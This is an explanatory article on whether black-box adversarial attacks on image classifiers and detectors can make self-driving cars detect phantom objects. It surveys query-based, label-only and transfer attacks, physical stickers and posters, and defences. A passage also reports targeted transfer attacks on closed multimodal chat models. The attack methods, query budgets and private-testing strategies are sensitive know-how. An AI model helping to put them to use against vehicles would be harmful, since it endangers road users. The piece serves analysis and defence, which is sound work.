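# Can a black-box attack on an image classifier make a self-driving car accept a phantom object?

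## The claim, the driving software, and what it means for an object to be accepted

An image classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns one label, such as "truck" or "stop sign", to a whole image or a cropped part of one. Researchers have known for more than a decade that a small, deliberate change to an image, often too small for a person to notice, can make a classifier give the wrong label. The altered image is called an adversarial example. An attacker can sometimes make one without knowing the model's parameters or design, and this is called a black-box attack. Self-driving cars also use models trained on images to find vehicles, pedestrians and obstacles.

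From these facts people often draw a conclusion about roads. If an outsider can fool an image classifier, the reasoning goes, then an outsider can also make a vehicle or obstacle that does not exist appear to a self-driving car on a highway, and the car will brake or swerve for it. An object that the car's software reports at a place where no such object exists is a phantom object. The step from a fooled classifier to a phantom object on the highway sounds short, but it takes six premises to get there:

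1. An attacker can fool the classifier without access to its inside.
2. Fooling it can create an object, and not only rename one that is already there.
3. The effect survives the real road, with a moving camera and changing light.
4. The false detection persists from frame to frame and gets a plausible distance.
5. The car's other sensors do not overrule it.
6. The car then acts dangerously.

Any of these can hold without the next, but people often treat evidence for the first as proof of the last. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones, warn that a successful attack on one component does not guarantee that the whole system will cause harm. They add that earlier surveys rarely examined this difference.

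Six premises can be unlikely to all hold even when each one is likely. If each had a probability of 0.8 given that the ones before it held (a figure used only for illustration), all six would hold with probability 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. An attacker beside a busy road might still be content with fooling one car in four. Some cars also have no other type of sensor that could overrule the camera, so an attack on them needs one fewer premise to hold.

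### One real car, 80 metres ahead

The perception stack is the chain of software that turns sensor data into a list of surrounding objects with their positions and speeds. Other software uses that list to predict what the objects will do, plan a path and control the car. Zhang and colleagues treat this modular layout as the standard one. To start with a real object rather than a phantom, suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and another car is 80 metres ahead in the same lane, travelling at 25 metres per second.

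The camera records the car ahead as a patch of pixels. If the lens has a focal length of *f*, measured in pixels, an object of width *W* at distance *Z* appears about *w = fW/Z* pixels wide. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a car 1.8 metres wide appears 45 pixels wide at 80 metres. An object detector is a model that finds objects in an image and gives each one a box, a label and a confidence score. For this patch, it might output a box labelled "car" with a score of 0.93. The software discards boxes that score below a set threshold.

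A flat image doesn't record distance, so the software has to infer it. The simplest way is to assume the object's real width and solve the formula for distance. If cars are about 1.8 metres wide and this one covers 45 pixels, it must be about 80 metres away. This method is sensitive to small errors, and a box only two pixels too narrow raises the estimate to almost 84 metres. Real systems also use other cues, such as the point where the tyres meet the road, and many use a neural network to make the whole estimate.

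The next image arrives a thirtieth of a second later, when the gap has shrunk by 17 centimetres. Tracking software matches the new box to the old one. After enough matches, it confirms a track, which is its record of one object over successive frames. It calculates the object's speed from the change in position over time. The software normally drops a box at this stage if it appears only once.

Next comes sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate of what is around the car. Radar picks up an echo from about 80 metres away, closing at 5 metres per second. LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points, picks up a cluster of points from the rear of the car ahead. With a real car all of this agrees. (Designs differ in whether they merge raw data or finished detections, and some fuse before they track.)

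The prediction software then extrapolates that the car ahead will probably hold its lane and speed. The planner chooses a path based on both the speed and the distance in the track. To avoid contact, a car closing a gap *d* at speed *v* must decelerate at *v²/2d* or more. For a closing speed of 5 metres per second and a gap of 80 metres, that is 0.16 m/s², which the driver of an ordinary car would get by lifting a foot off the accelerator. If the track described a stationary object at the same spot, the closing speed would be 30 metres per second and the required deceleration 5.6 m/s², a hard stop at more than half the acceleration of gravity. Finally, a controller turns the plan into brake pressure and steering angle.

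A phantom car that moves with traffic poses a very different threat from one that stands still, even if the detector puts the same box around both.

Some cars have a final check. The American robotaxi company Waymo describes a separate safety layer in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). This layer tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. It may not stop a car from braking for a phantom object, because a needless stop is within the car's physical limits and risks a collision mainly when someone is close behind.

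An error can disappear or grow as it passes from one stage of this chain to the next. Zhang and colleagues graded errors by properties such as how many frames they last and how near to the car they appear, then worked out which ones could affect later stages. In their scheme, an attack that works in fewer than 90 percent of frames gets at most a middling grade for continuity, yet a tracker can bridge the missing frames and produce a steady object. Their worked example is a false vehicle that an attacker injects into LiDAR data. Placing it within 5 metres of the car, close enough to trigger hard braking directly, remains difficult against modern sensors. But a moving false vehicle at medium range can produce a lasting track, from which the prediction software computes a conflict close to the car, and the planner then brakes. Their graph of these routes reflects expert judgement about which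 are possible and does not estimate how often real cars would brake.

### Where the image classifier sits

None of the steps above used an image classifier. The object detector found and labelled the car in a single pass, and many perception stacks have no separate classifier. Where one exists, it usually works on a small crop from a detector, for instance to tell whether a traffic light is red or green. Such a classifier can mislabel an object but can't add one to the scene, because it only receives what another model has found.

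The industry has also been moving away from small single-purpose models. Waymo says early self-driving software used separate modules to detect pedestrians, track cars and tell when a light turned green, and that this became impossible to maintain. The company has since consolidated them into fewer, larger models. Other developers go further and train end-to-end systems, in which one network turns camera images into driving commands and may never produce a list of objects. Zhang and colleagues left such systems out of their survey.

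An experiment on a stand-alone image classifier tests a part that the target car may not contain. The experiment is still useful because detectors and classifiers are both neural networks and share many weaknesses, but researchers have to show the weakness again in the detector.

### Three grades of acceptance

Whether a car "accepts" a phantom object depends on how far down the chain the object gets. It is worth keeping three grades apart.

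- **A detection in one frame.** The object detector outputs a box for the phantom, above its confidence threshold, in a single image.
- **A confirmed track.** The software has matched detections over enough frames to keep the phantom on its list of surrounding objects, with a position and a speed.
- **An action.** The car brakes or steers because of the phantom.

Most published attack figures concern the lowest grade, model-level success, which means that the attack changes the output of a single model, usually counted frame by frame. System-level success means that the attack changes what the whole car reports to the driver or does. Model-level success rates are a poor guide to system-level success. Two attacks could each work in 50 percent of frames as a car approaches, yet leave the car with quite different decisions to make. If one succeeds in every second frame from 100 metres on, a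 tracker may well hold the object the whole way. If the other succeeds in every frame but only over the last 50 metres, the phantom appears late and close.

An object shown on the dashboard falls somewhere between a track and an action. A Tesla's touchscreen shows the vehicles and pedestrians that the software has detected. According to *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of Tesla's Model Y manual, highlighted objects are those the system is actively controlling for, and the display may omit things the system takes into account. A phantom on the screen is therefore good evidence that the software reported an object, but showing that the car would brake for it requires a test in which the car drives itself.

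### What cameras, radar and LiDAR measure

Cameras record colour and texture in fine detail. They are the cheapest of the three sensors and the only ones that can read a road sign or tell a red light from a green one. However, they don't measure distance directly, and they depend on external light. InsideEVs lists sun glare, fog, airborne dust, rain and snow among the concerns about Tesla's camera-based robotaxis. Dirt on the lens is also a problem, so Waymo (2026) fits its cameras with cleaning systems.

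LiDAR supplies its own light, so it works by day or night. A laser pulse takes about 530 billionths of a second to reach a car 80 metres away and return, and half that time multiplied by the speed of light gives the distance. Waymo says its LiDAR captures 3D geometry with millimetre-level precision. LiDAR mostly records shape, so it can detect a flat panel 40 metres ahead but is of little use for reading what is painted on it. Heavy spray and snow scatter the pulses, and highly reflective signs can distort the point cloud around them. Waymo redesigned its latest LiDAR to avoid that distortion.

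Radar sends out radio waves and measures distance from the delay of the echo and speed from the shift in the echo's frequency (the Doppler effect). It can therefore measure closing speed in a single reading, while a camera needs several frames to work it out. It also keeps working through rain, fog and dust. Older automotive radar captures little detail, so it may receive much the same echo from a stopped car as from a metal plate on the road. The imaging radar on Waymo's newest cars captures more detail and also estimates an object's size.

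An attacker's image of a car can have the right colours and outline for a camera but still give radar or LiDAR nothing car-shaped to measure at the right distance. How much this protects the self-driving car depends on what the fusion software does when the sensors disagree.

### Who is driving, and with which sensors

SAE International, an engineering standards body, numbers the levels of driving automation from 0 to 5, of which Levels 2 and 4 matter most here. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but the human remains the driver. Fortune (2025) describes it as closer to driver assistance than to autonomy, because the driver must be fully alert and ready to take over at all times. At Level 4 the system drives alone, within the areas and conditions its maker has approved. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* defines its Level 4 mode as performing the entire driving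 task without human input.

The possible effects of a phantom object depend on the car's level of automation. A Level 2 driver who can see that the road is empty can override the car, in a Tesla by pressing the accelerator. This takes a second or two, during which a car at highway speed travels 30 to 60 metres. In a Level 4 car, nobody can step in this way, but such cars tend to carry more sensors, with one large exception.

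Waymo uses all three types. Its sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, 4 LiDARs and 6 radars, with overlapping views up to 500 metres away, according to Waymo (2024). The previous generation had 29 cameras and 5 LiDARs, by Electrek's count. Waymo now needs fewer cameras to see all around the car because each new one has 17 megapixels. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also combines cameras, radars and LiDARs. Zoox's *The robotaxi designed around you* (2025) gives a range of more than 150 metres in every direction, with overlapping fields of view. The Robot Report also lists long-wave infrared cameras, which register heat.

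Tesla is the exception. It began removing radar from its cars in 2021, according to Thubron's *Tesla is dropping ultrasonic sensors from new vehicles*. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system, models the surroundings using cameras on all sides of the car. Tesla's driverless cars take the same approach. The Cybercab, a two-seater that Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026) lists as Level 4, usually has no steering wheel or pedals. It has eight exterior cameras and no LiDAR, according to BGR's *Tesla Launches Its Self-Driving Cybercab Right On Time (Sort Of)* (2026).

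Waymo argues that its 200 million driverless miles prove that cameras alone are not enough. The company has an interest in that conclusion. Axios notes in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that the safety standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would also favour Waymo.

Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) counts 1.48 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which requires human supervision. Tesla's driverless fleet is much smaller, with about 1,307 robotaxis registered in Texas in November, according to IBTimes Australia's *10 Things You Must Know About Tesla's Cybercab* (2026). The robotaxi service runs without a supervisor on board in cities in Texas and Florida, but still has one in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo logs about 500,000 trips a week across 11 cities, according to Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026).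 So most of the cars that depend on cameras alone still have a person behind the wheel, while most driverless trips in the United States take place in cars with LiDAR and radar.

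## Attacking an image classifier without seeing inside it

A digital image is a list of numbers. A colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 of them, because each pixel has one value each for red, green and blue. Let *x* stand for that list, with every value scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let *f(x)* be the label that the classifier assigns to it. To make an adversarial example, an attacker picks a label *t* and looks for a list of changes *d* that meets two conditions:

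- *f(x + d) = t*
- no value in *d* is larger than *e*, up or down

The bound *e* keeps the altered image close to the original. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) set it at 0.05, so no pixel value could move by more than a twentieth of its range. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which coined the term "adversarial example", Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) instead searched for the smallest *d* that produced the chosen label. In one demonstration, they made a leading classifier of the time label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich".

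A targeted attack must make the classifier output a label the attacker chose, which is much harder than an untargeted attack, where any wrong label counts as a success. The targeted figures are the better guide to phantom objects, since an attacker who wants the software to detect a vehicle gains little from a different wrong label.

### Why the gradient makes it easy

Someone who has the model can find *d* almost instantly. The tool is the gradient, a list that gives, for each pixel value, how fast the classifier's error would grow if that value rose slightly. Developers train neural networks with gradients, so the software for computing them is standard, and one pass forward and one backward through the network yield the whole list. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-line recipe:

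*d = e · sign(∇J)*

Here *J* is the error for the correct label and *∇J* is its gradient. Every pixel value moves by *e*, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. (This is the untargeted version. For a targeted attack, the attacker lowers the error for the label *t* instead.)

The recipe works because many tiny changes add up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights of about 0.01 in size (an illustrative figure). If an attacker moves each of the 268,203 values by 0.007 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by about 19. Random noise of the same strength typically shifts it by about 0.04, because the changes mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave enough like weighted sums for the same thing to happen. Changing each pixel value by 0.007 was enough to make GoogLeNet, another leading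 classifier, mislabel a photograph.

A black-box attacker cannot compute the classifier's gradient, so they need another way to work out how to change the image. There are three known methods. The attacker can query the classifier and read its scores, query it and read only its labels, or compute the gradient on a different model and hope that the resulting image also fools the target.

### Reading the scores

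Many classifiers return a confidence score for each label. An attacker can then estimate the gradient by raising one pixel value a little, lowering it a little and comparing the scores. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, used this formula for pixel value number *i*:

*gᵢ ≈ [F(x + h·uᵢ) − F(x − h·uᵢ)] / 2h*

*F* is a number computed from the scores that measures how far the attack is from succeeding, *h* is a very small step, and *uᵢ* is a list with a 1 in position *i* and zeros everywhere else. Each pixel value requires two queries, so a full gradient for a 299 by 299 image takes 536,406 queries, and an attack can take hundreds of gradient steps.

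Chen and colleagues reduced the number of queries needed by updating 128 values at a time and searching for a coarse 32-by-32-pixel pattern, which they stretched over the full image. Their untargeted attack on Inception-v3, a classifier with 1,000 labels, succeeded on 88.9 percent of 150 images, using up to 384,000 queries per image.

A year later, Ilyas and colleagues needed far fewer queries. They shifted all the pixel values at once in random directions and averaged the effects on the score. Against the same classifier, their targeted attack succeeded on 99.2 percent of 1,000 images with a median of 11,550 queries. They also fooled Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned scores for only a few top labels. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) reports that one such image requires about 20,000 queries.

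### Reading only the label

The formula fails without scores because a tiny change to one pixel value almost never changes the label, so the difference is zero. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, avoided this problem by starting with a picture that already had the label they wanted. To make a picture of a cat that the classifier labels "dalmatian", they took a real picture of a dalmatian and made it more like the cat picture in small random steps, keeping a step only if the label stayed the same. After about 10,000 queries, a person would clearly see a cat, but the classifier still labelled the picture "dalmatian".

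Brendel and colleagues' attack needed about 1.2 million queries to make the change to an image as small as it could in untargeted tests, where any wrong label counted. The label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues needed a median of 2.7 million queries to produce a chosen label while keeping the change within *e* = 0.05. Brendel and colleagues named autonomous cars among the systems to which label-only attacks apply, because an outsider can observe only what such a system decides, but they didn't test one. They did attack two commercial models from Clarifai, which were harder to fool than the research models and sometimes required visible noise.

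Some attacks now need far fewer queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) still reports that label-only attacks can take up to tens of thousands of very similar queries. But Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, designed an attack for query limits that can be below 100. It takes its starting direction from statistics of the image itself, which requires no queries, and then reverses the direction of change in whole regions at a time. A rough direction is good enough. Liu and colleagues cite earlier findings that an attacker succeeds more than 70 percent of the time after getting the sign right for the most important 20 to 30 percent of the gradient. Their attack outperformed earlier label-only methods on research classifiers and commercial services, most clearly when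 few queries were allowed.

Some attacks now combine a substitute model with queries to the target classifier. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) uses the substitute's gradients to guide queries that return only a label.

### GRAPHITE: a label-only attack for real objects

All of these attacks set individual pixel values, which nobody can do to a road sign. *GRAPHITE* (Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2020) is a label-only attack that can be applied with stickers and keeps working as the viewing angle and light change. It starts by laying a picture of the target sign over the victim sign, for instance a 30 km/h speed limit over a stop sign. It then removes the pieces of the overlay that contribute least and adjusts the colours of the rest.

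The method judges each version by generating 100 simulated views of it and measuring the share that the classifier labels as the target. An attacker can use this share as a score because it changes gradually, whereas a single label is only a yes or a no. The drawback is that each judgement requires 100 queries.

Feng and colleagues tested the attack on all 1,806 pairings of 43 traffic signs. On average, the altered area covered 17 percent of the image, the classifier gave the target label in 78 percent of simulated views, and the attack took 126,000 queries. When each judgement used only one view, the method found an attack for 92 percent of the pairs in an average of 566 queries, but the classifier then gave the target label in only about a fifth of views.

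They also put printed stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 14 positions in three kinds of light. The classifier labelled it a 30 km/h speed limit sign in 201 of 210 pictures. In a video from a car driving towards the sign, the attack worked in 97.5 percent of the frames analysed. A second design, which imitated a pedestrian sign, worked in 82.1 percent.

These results are strong, but GRAPHITE changed the label of a real object, and its target was a research classifier that received small, cropped pictures of signs. A separate object detector had already found the stop sign and cropped it from the scene, though a person did the cropping in some distant frames.

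### Transfer from a substitute model

In a transfer attack, the attacker uses the gradient of a substitute model to make an adversarial image, then tries the image on the real target. Szegedy and colleagues discovered that this can work. They made adversarial examples for several small handwritten-digit classifiers and tested the examples on the other classifiers, which mislabelled between 2 and 87 percent of them, depending on the pair.

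Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed a practical way to attack models they could not inspect. They sent synthetic images to a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, used the labels it returned to train a substitute, and designed adversarial examples against the substitute. MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24 percent of them. In a similar test reported in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), a handwritten-digit model hosted by Amazon mislabelled 96.19 percent of the adversarial examples after 800 queries.

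Those attacks were untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counted as a success. Targeted attacks, which must produce a particular label, are harder to transfer. In Chen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the best substitute attack succeeded in 76.1 percent of untargeted attempts and 11.5 percent of targeted ones.

Transfer has improved a lot since then. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) reports average success rates of 89.9 to 98.4 percent between image classifiers, depending on the substitute. The attack also worked across different types of network. Images made with ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, as the substitute fooled four newer transformer-based classifiers 86.5 percent of the time.

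Targeted transfer now works against closed commercial products too. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on chat models that accept images. The researchers designed each image on five openly available models, changed no pixel value by more than about 0.06, and asked the target model to describe the image briefly. An attack counted as a success if another AI model judged that the description matched the attacker's chosen picture. In August 2026, attacks succeeded 66.7 percent of the time across five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, ranging from 55.7 percent on GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2 percent on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

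*JECA^2* (2026) found much weaker transfer to closed models of this kind, between 11.9 and 18.2 percent, against 2.7 percent for random noise. Its attack targeted forensic models, which detect fake images, and used such models as substitutes. The most likely reason for the gap is that Jia and colleagues used general-purpose substitutes, which probably resemble the image-processing parts of the chat models more closely. A car's network learns from driving footage and produces a different kind of output, so an attacker with off-the-shelf substitutes may do no better than *JECA^2* did.

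### How robust classifiers are now

The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which developers make adversarial examples and train the model to label them correctly. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on handwritten digits, the error rate on such examples fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Twelve years later, it still only reduces the problem, and the attack by Liu and colleagues also works on adversarially trained classifiers. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), a study of 36 models, found that adversarial examples transfer better when the substitute is adversarially trained, so a developer who publishes such a model gives attackers a better tool.

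Another defence is to clean up the image before it reaches the classifier. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) notes that even routine image compression can greatly weaken an attack. Compression did less against the newest attack. When Jia and colleagues tested six such defences on six commercial models, JPEG compression lowered the attack's success rate only from 85.5 to 80.3 percent. The strongest defence, a filter that is itself a neural network, lowered it to 58.7 percent.

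*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes an attack that searches for natural-looking changes to an image rather than adding pixel noise. The attack's results transferred to several types of network, including adversarially trained ones, more reliably than those of the other query-based attacks in the comparison.

### What each route needs from a car

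Reading scores is hardest for the attacker, because a car doesn't show them to its driver. The estimate also depends on changes too small for a camera to record. Chen and colleagues used a step *h* of 0.0001, about a fortieth of the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. An attacker would have to feed pixel values directly into the model and read out its scores.

Labels are easier to get, since some cars display the vehicles they have detected. Showing the car thousands of slightly different images is difficult. At one drive-past a minute, 10,000 queries take about 167 hours, or a week without a break. If the attacker has the car's computer on a workbench and can feed it 30 frames a second, they take about 6 minutes. The table shows how long the attacks above would take at each speed.

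| Attack | Queries | One drive-past a minute | 30 frames a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, labels, one view per judgement | 566 | 9 hours | 19 seconds |
| Ilyas and colleagues, scores | 11,550 | 8 days | 6 minutes |
| Feng and colleagues, labels, 100 views per judgement | 126,000 | 88 days | 70 minutes |
| Brendel and colleagues, labels, smallest change | 1.2 million | 2.3 years | 11 hours |
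| Ilyas and colleagues, labels | 2.7 million | 5.1 years | 25 hours |

The bench times are optimistic because the tracker drops boxes that appear in only one frame, so an attacker who reads the finished output may have to show each image for several frames. At ten frames per query, the 6 minutes become almost an hour. The extra time would hardly deter an attacker, but it is harder to get a proprietary computer to accept the attacker's images and then find out how it classifies them.

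An attacker can buy the same model of car as the target and test query attacks on it in private, even if its software is closed and it returns no scores. Feng and colleagues point out that a deployed model must reveal its final decision to be useful, however well its maker hides its inner workings. If the target car runs the same software version, a pattern that works on the attacker's car has a good chance of working on it too.

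Private testing also avoids the rate limits and fees that Ilyas and colleagues mention as obstacles to attacking online services. At Clarifai's 2018 prices, a million queries cost about $2,400. Some services can also check for long runs of similar queries, which suggest an attack, although Blacklight, a defence of this type, detected none of the attacks by Liu and colleagues. When an attacker tests a car privately, there may be nobody watching for such queries. The maker's main advantage is that it can replace the network through a software update, after which the attacker has to test again.

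A transfer attack needs the least access to the car, because the attacker does all the design work on a substitute model and uses the car only to check the result. This makes it the realistic route against a closed product. Even a low transfer rate may be enough. Suppose each design has a 10 percent chance of working on the car, about the rate *JECA^2* reports for closed models. An attacker who tests 20 designs, at one drive-past a minute, has an 88 percent chance that at least one works (1 − 0.9²⁰) within 20 minutes. The true chance is lower because designs from the same substitute tend to fail together, but using more substitutes and more designs would raise it.

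The first premise, that an attacker can fool the classifier without seeing inside it, therefore holds for image classifiers in general. It is plausible for the classifier in a particular car, but only tests on that car can confirm it.

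## Changing a label and making an object appear

An image classifier labels every image it receives. A model with 1,000 labels will assign one of them even to a photograph of empty road, so an attacker only has to change which one. An object detector can report that it found no objects. It scores thousands of regions of the image and rejects nearly all of them as background, so an attacker who wants a phantom object has to turn one of those rejections into a detection. The second premise, that fooling the model can create an object, therefore needs its own evidence.

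An attack that fools a classifier may not fool a detector. One research group had altered stop signs with posters and stickers so that a sign classifier mislabelled them. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on that group's pictures and videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues suspected that cropping explained the difference. The classifier had received crops of 32 by 32 pixels in which the sign always filled the frame. A detector has to draw its own box and rarely draws it exactly, so the pattern's position within the box keeps changing. The detector may also use the sign's surroundings, which the crop removes.

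Two months after their result, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) presented new physical patterns that, unlike the earlier ones, did fool a detector.

### From candidate box to detection

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) attacks YOLO v2, an older detector that illustrates how a detector arrives at its final boxes. YOLO v2 divides the image into 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each, for 1,805 candidates in total. Its successor, YOLO v3, uses 52 by 52 cells for small objects alone. For each candidate *i*, YOLO v2 estimates the probability *Cᵢ* that the box contains an object and the probability *pᵢ(c)* that the object belongs to class *c*.

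A phantom object must first pass the detector's confidence threshold. The software multiplies *Cᵢ* by the highest class probability and discards the box if the product is too low. Eykholt and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1 for YOLO v2, so a box with *Cᵢ* = 0.2 and a class probability of 0.5 would only just reach it. Their copy of Faster R-CNN had a threshold of 0.8. A phantom that passes easily in one detector may therefore fail in another just because the threshold is higher.

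The box also needs a plausible size and place. With the lens from the earlier example, a "car" box 200 pixels wide would represent a car only 18 metres ahead. A box in the sky is useless to the attacker. Detectors themselves are also sensitive to whether an object has a reasonable background and position, as Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) found in *Seeing isn't Believing*.

Finally, the software removes overlapping boxes, a step called non-maximum suppression. It measures overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes 45 pixels wide and 40 high, one shifted 5 pixels sideways, share 1,600 of the 2,000 pixels they cover, an overlap of 0.8, and most detectors would keep only the one with the higher score. This can help an attacker, because one pattern tends to produce a cluster of boxes, which the software reduces to a single object. It can also remove a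 phantom that overlaps a real car if the car's box has a higher score.

### Three objectives

An attacker could have three aims, shown below in the same symbols. *T* is the threshold, *y* is the true class and *t* is the class the attacker wants.

| Attack | Objective | Boxes the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | raise *pᵢ(t)* above *pᵢ(y)* and keep *Cᵢ* high | those around one real object |
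| Hiding | push the largest *Cᵢ · pᵢ(y)* below *T* | every box that might catch the object |
| Appearing | raise *Cⱼ · pⱼ(t)* above *T* | one box *j* on empty background |

A hiding attack fails if a single candidate slips through, whereas an appearing attack needs only one candidate out of thousands. The difficulty is that both of its numbers start near zero. Zhao and colleagues, whose terms "hiding attack" and "appearing attack" are used here, minimised this quantity:

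*(1 − Cⱼ) + β · Σ (pⱼ(c) − y(c))²*

In this formula, *y(c)* is 1 for the wanted class and 0 for every other, the sum runs over all classes, and *β* sets the balance between the two terms. The first term makes the detector report that something is there, and it has no counterpart in a classifier. The second term is much like a targeted attack on a classifier.

Faint changes to an image can make a detector report objects that aren't there, if the attacker controls the pixel values. In *TOG*, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) made detectors report many false objects with high confidence while changing no pixel value by more than 0.031. On a standard set of photographs, YOLO v3's accuracy score fell from 83.4 to 1.4 out of 100. But the false boxes were numerous and imprecise, which is very different from making one car appear in a chosen lane.

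Printed patterns give the attacker more control over where the phantom object appears. Eykholt and colleagues put several copies of a sticker on a wall and a cupboard, and YOLO v2 reported stop signs in 25 to 79 percent of video frames filmed from within about 3 metres. They called these results preliminary. Zhao and colleagues used a 60-centimetre poster, which YOLO v3 reported as a stop sign in over 98 percent of frames at 5 to 10 metres on a cloudy day. In sunshine the rate dropped quickly beyond 15 metres. Both groups had full access to the detector when they designed the patterns.

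Zhao and colleagues made stop signs, people and traffic lights appear, but not vehicles. Size would be a problem for a phantom vehicle, because a 60-centimetre poster covers only as many pixels as a real car three times as far away.

### Four kinds of false input

"Fooling the AI" can mean at least four different things, and not all of them depend on the weakness that adversarial examples revealed. In the strict sense, an attacker exploits that weakness when the model's output differs from what a person would see in the same image.

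A faint perturbation, like the one Chow and colleagues used, clearly qualifies. So does a conspicuous printed pattern such as Zhao and colleagues' poster, because few people would call it a stop sign. Dropping the limit *e* on how far each pixel value may move lets the attacker make a pattern that a camera can record from a distance.

A recognisable picture of an object does not count as a black-box attack on the classifier, because a person shown a photograph of a car would also say "car". The attacker needs no gradient, queries or substitute model, and exploits only the model's failure to check whether the object is flat. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), which describes projecting fake lane lines onto a track, also distinguishes such attacks, which exploit what the model is meant to do, from those that exploit its vulnerabilities.

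A false signal injected into a sensor acts before any model runs. Laser pulses fired into a LiDAR can create false points, and light shone into a camera can create false patches in the image. Neither needs a fragile classifier, although an attacker can combine signal injection with an attack on the classifier. *GhostImage* (2020) does this by injecting light patterns into a camera to fool a classifier. It assumes that an object detector has already cropped out the region containing the pattern, which is the step that premise 2 has to establish. It suggests that an attacker could design the pattern to trigger the detector as well.

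Some designs are hard to classify as either adversarial examples or pictures. *PHANTOM* (2025) uses distorted road markings that look like a solid object from one viewpoint, and calls them adversarial examples. But a person might also see the object from that viewpoint, which would make the markings pictures by the strict test.

### Signs made with a text-to-image model

Older printed patterns often look like coloured noise and work poorly on detectors other than the one used to design them. In simulated scenes, Zhao and colleagues' pattern worked 98.6 percent of the time on its original detector but 0.5 to 20.4 percent on seven others. These figures come from *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduces DiffSign, an appearing attack designed to solve both problems.

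DiffSign uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture that matches a text prompt. The prompt describes a traffic sign but replaces a feature that people rely on, for instance by putting a painted ghost where the word "STOP" should be. DiffSign pastes the picture into a road scene, runs a detector on the scene and computes two errors. The first falls as the detector becomes more confident that the target sign is present, and the second falls as the picture better matches the disguise in the prompt, according to CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. DiffSign then uses the gradient of the combined errors to adjust the diffusion model's inputs, so it searches through fairly natural-looking pictures instead of individual pixel values.

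Ma and colleagues printed the results as 60-centimetre posters and filmed them from up to 30 metres away. The detector identified the wanted sign in 83.3 percent of frames overall. The stop-sign version worked in 85.4 percent of frames in sunshine, 74.7 percent under cloud and 47.8 percent at night. The version for a 5 km/h speed limit stayed above 96 percent in all three conditions. On six detectors not used in the design, the stop-sign version worked in 64 to 100 percent of frames. In a driving simulator, the car stopped for it in all ten runs. Two production cars also detected signs that were not there.

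Of 121 participants, 21 percent said the image contained a real stop sign, compared with 90 percent for a genuine one. Only 41 percent thought the image was likely to appear in daily life, so some participants found it unusual.

A separate test shows that people and detectors rely on different features of a stop sign. When Ma and colleagues left out the word "STOP", only 19 percent of images looked like a stop sign to people, but the detector still reported one in 82 percent. Leaving out the octagonal shape lowered the detector's figure to 62 percent. DiffSign keeps much of what the detector relies on and removes what people rely on, so its images fall somewhere between a pattern and a picture of a sign. Resemblance alone is not enough to fool the detector, however, as success with stop signs fell to 0.9 percent without the error term that involves the detector.

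The defences they tried were either weak or expensive:

- NutNet, which uses a generative model to find suspicious regions, cut the attack's success rate to 44 percent. With it running, the system detected only 4 percent of genuine signs.
- SAC, which masks suspicious regions, left the attack working 58 percent of the time.
- NAPGuard, a second detector that looks for adversarial patches, preserved 97 percent of genuine detections but let 83 percent of attacks through.
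- ContraNet, which checks whether an image's meaning fits its label, caught the designs without text and missed designs that contained some.

Simple filters such as JPEG compression and blurring helped in part at high strength. NutNet is plainly unsuitable for a car, because missing 96 percent of real signs is worse than stopping for an occasional false one. Ma and colleagues suggest making detectors give more weight to text, so that an attacker would have to add readable words, which people would notice.

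### A speed sign, a photograph, a T-shirt and a lorry

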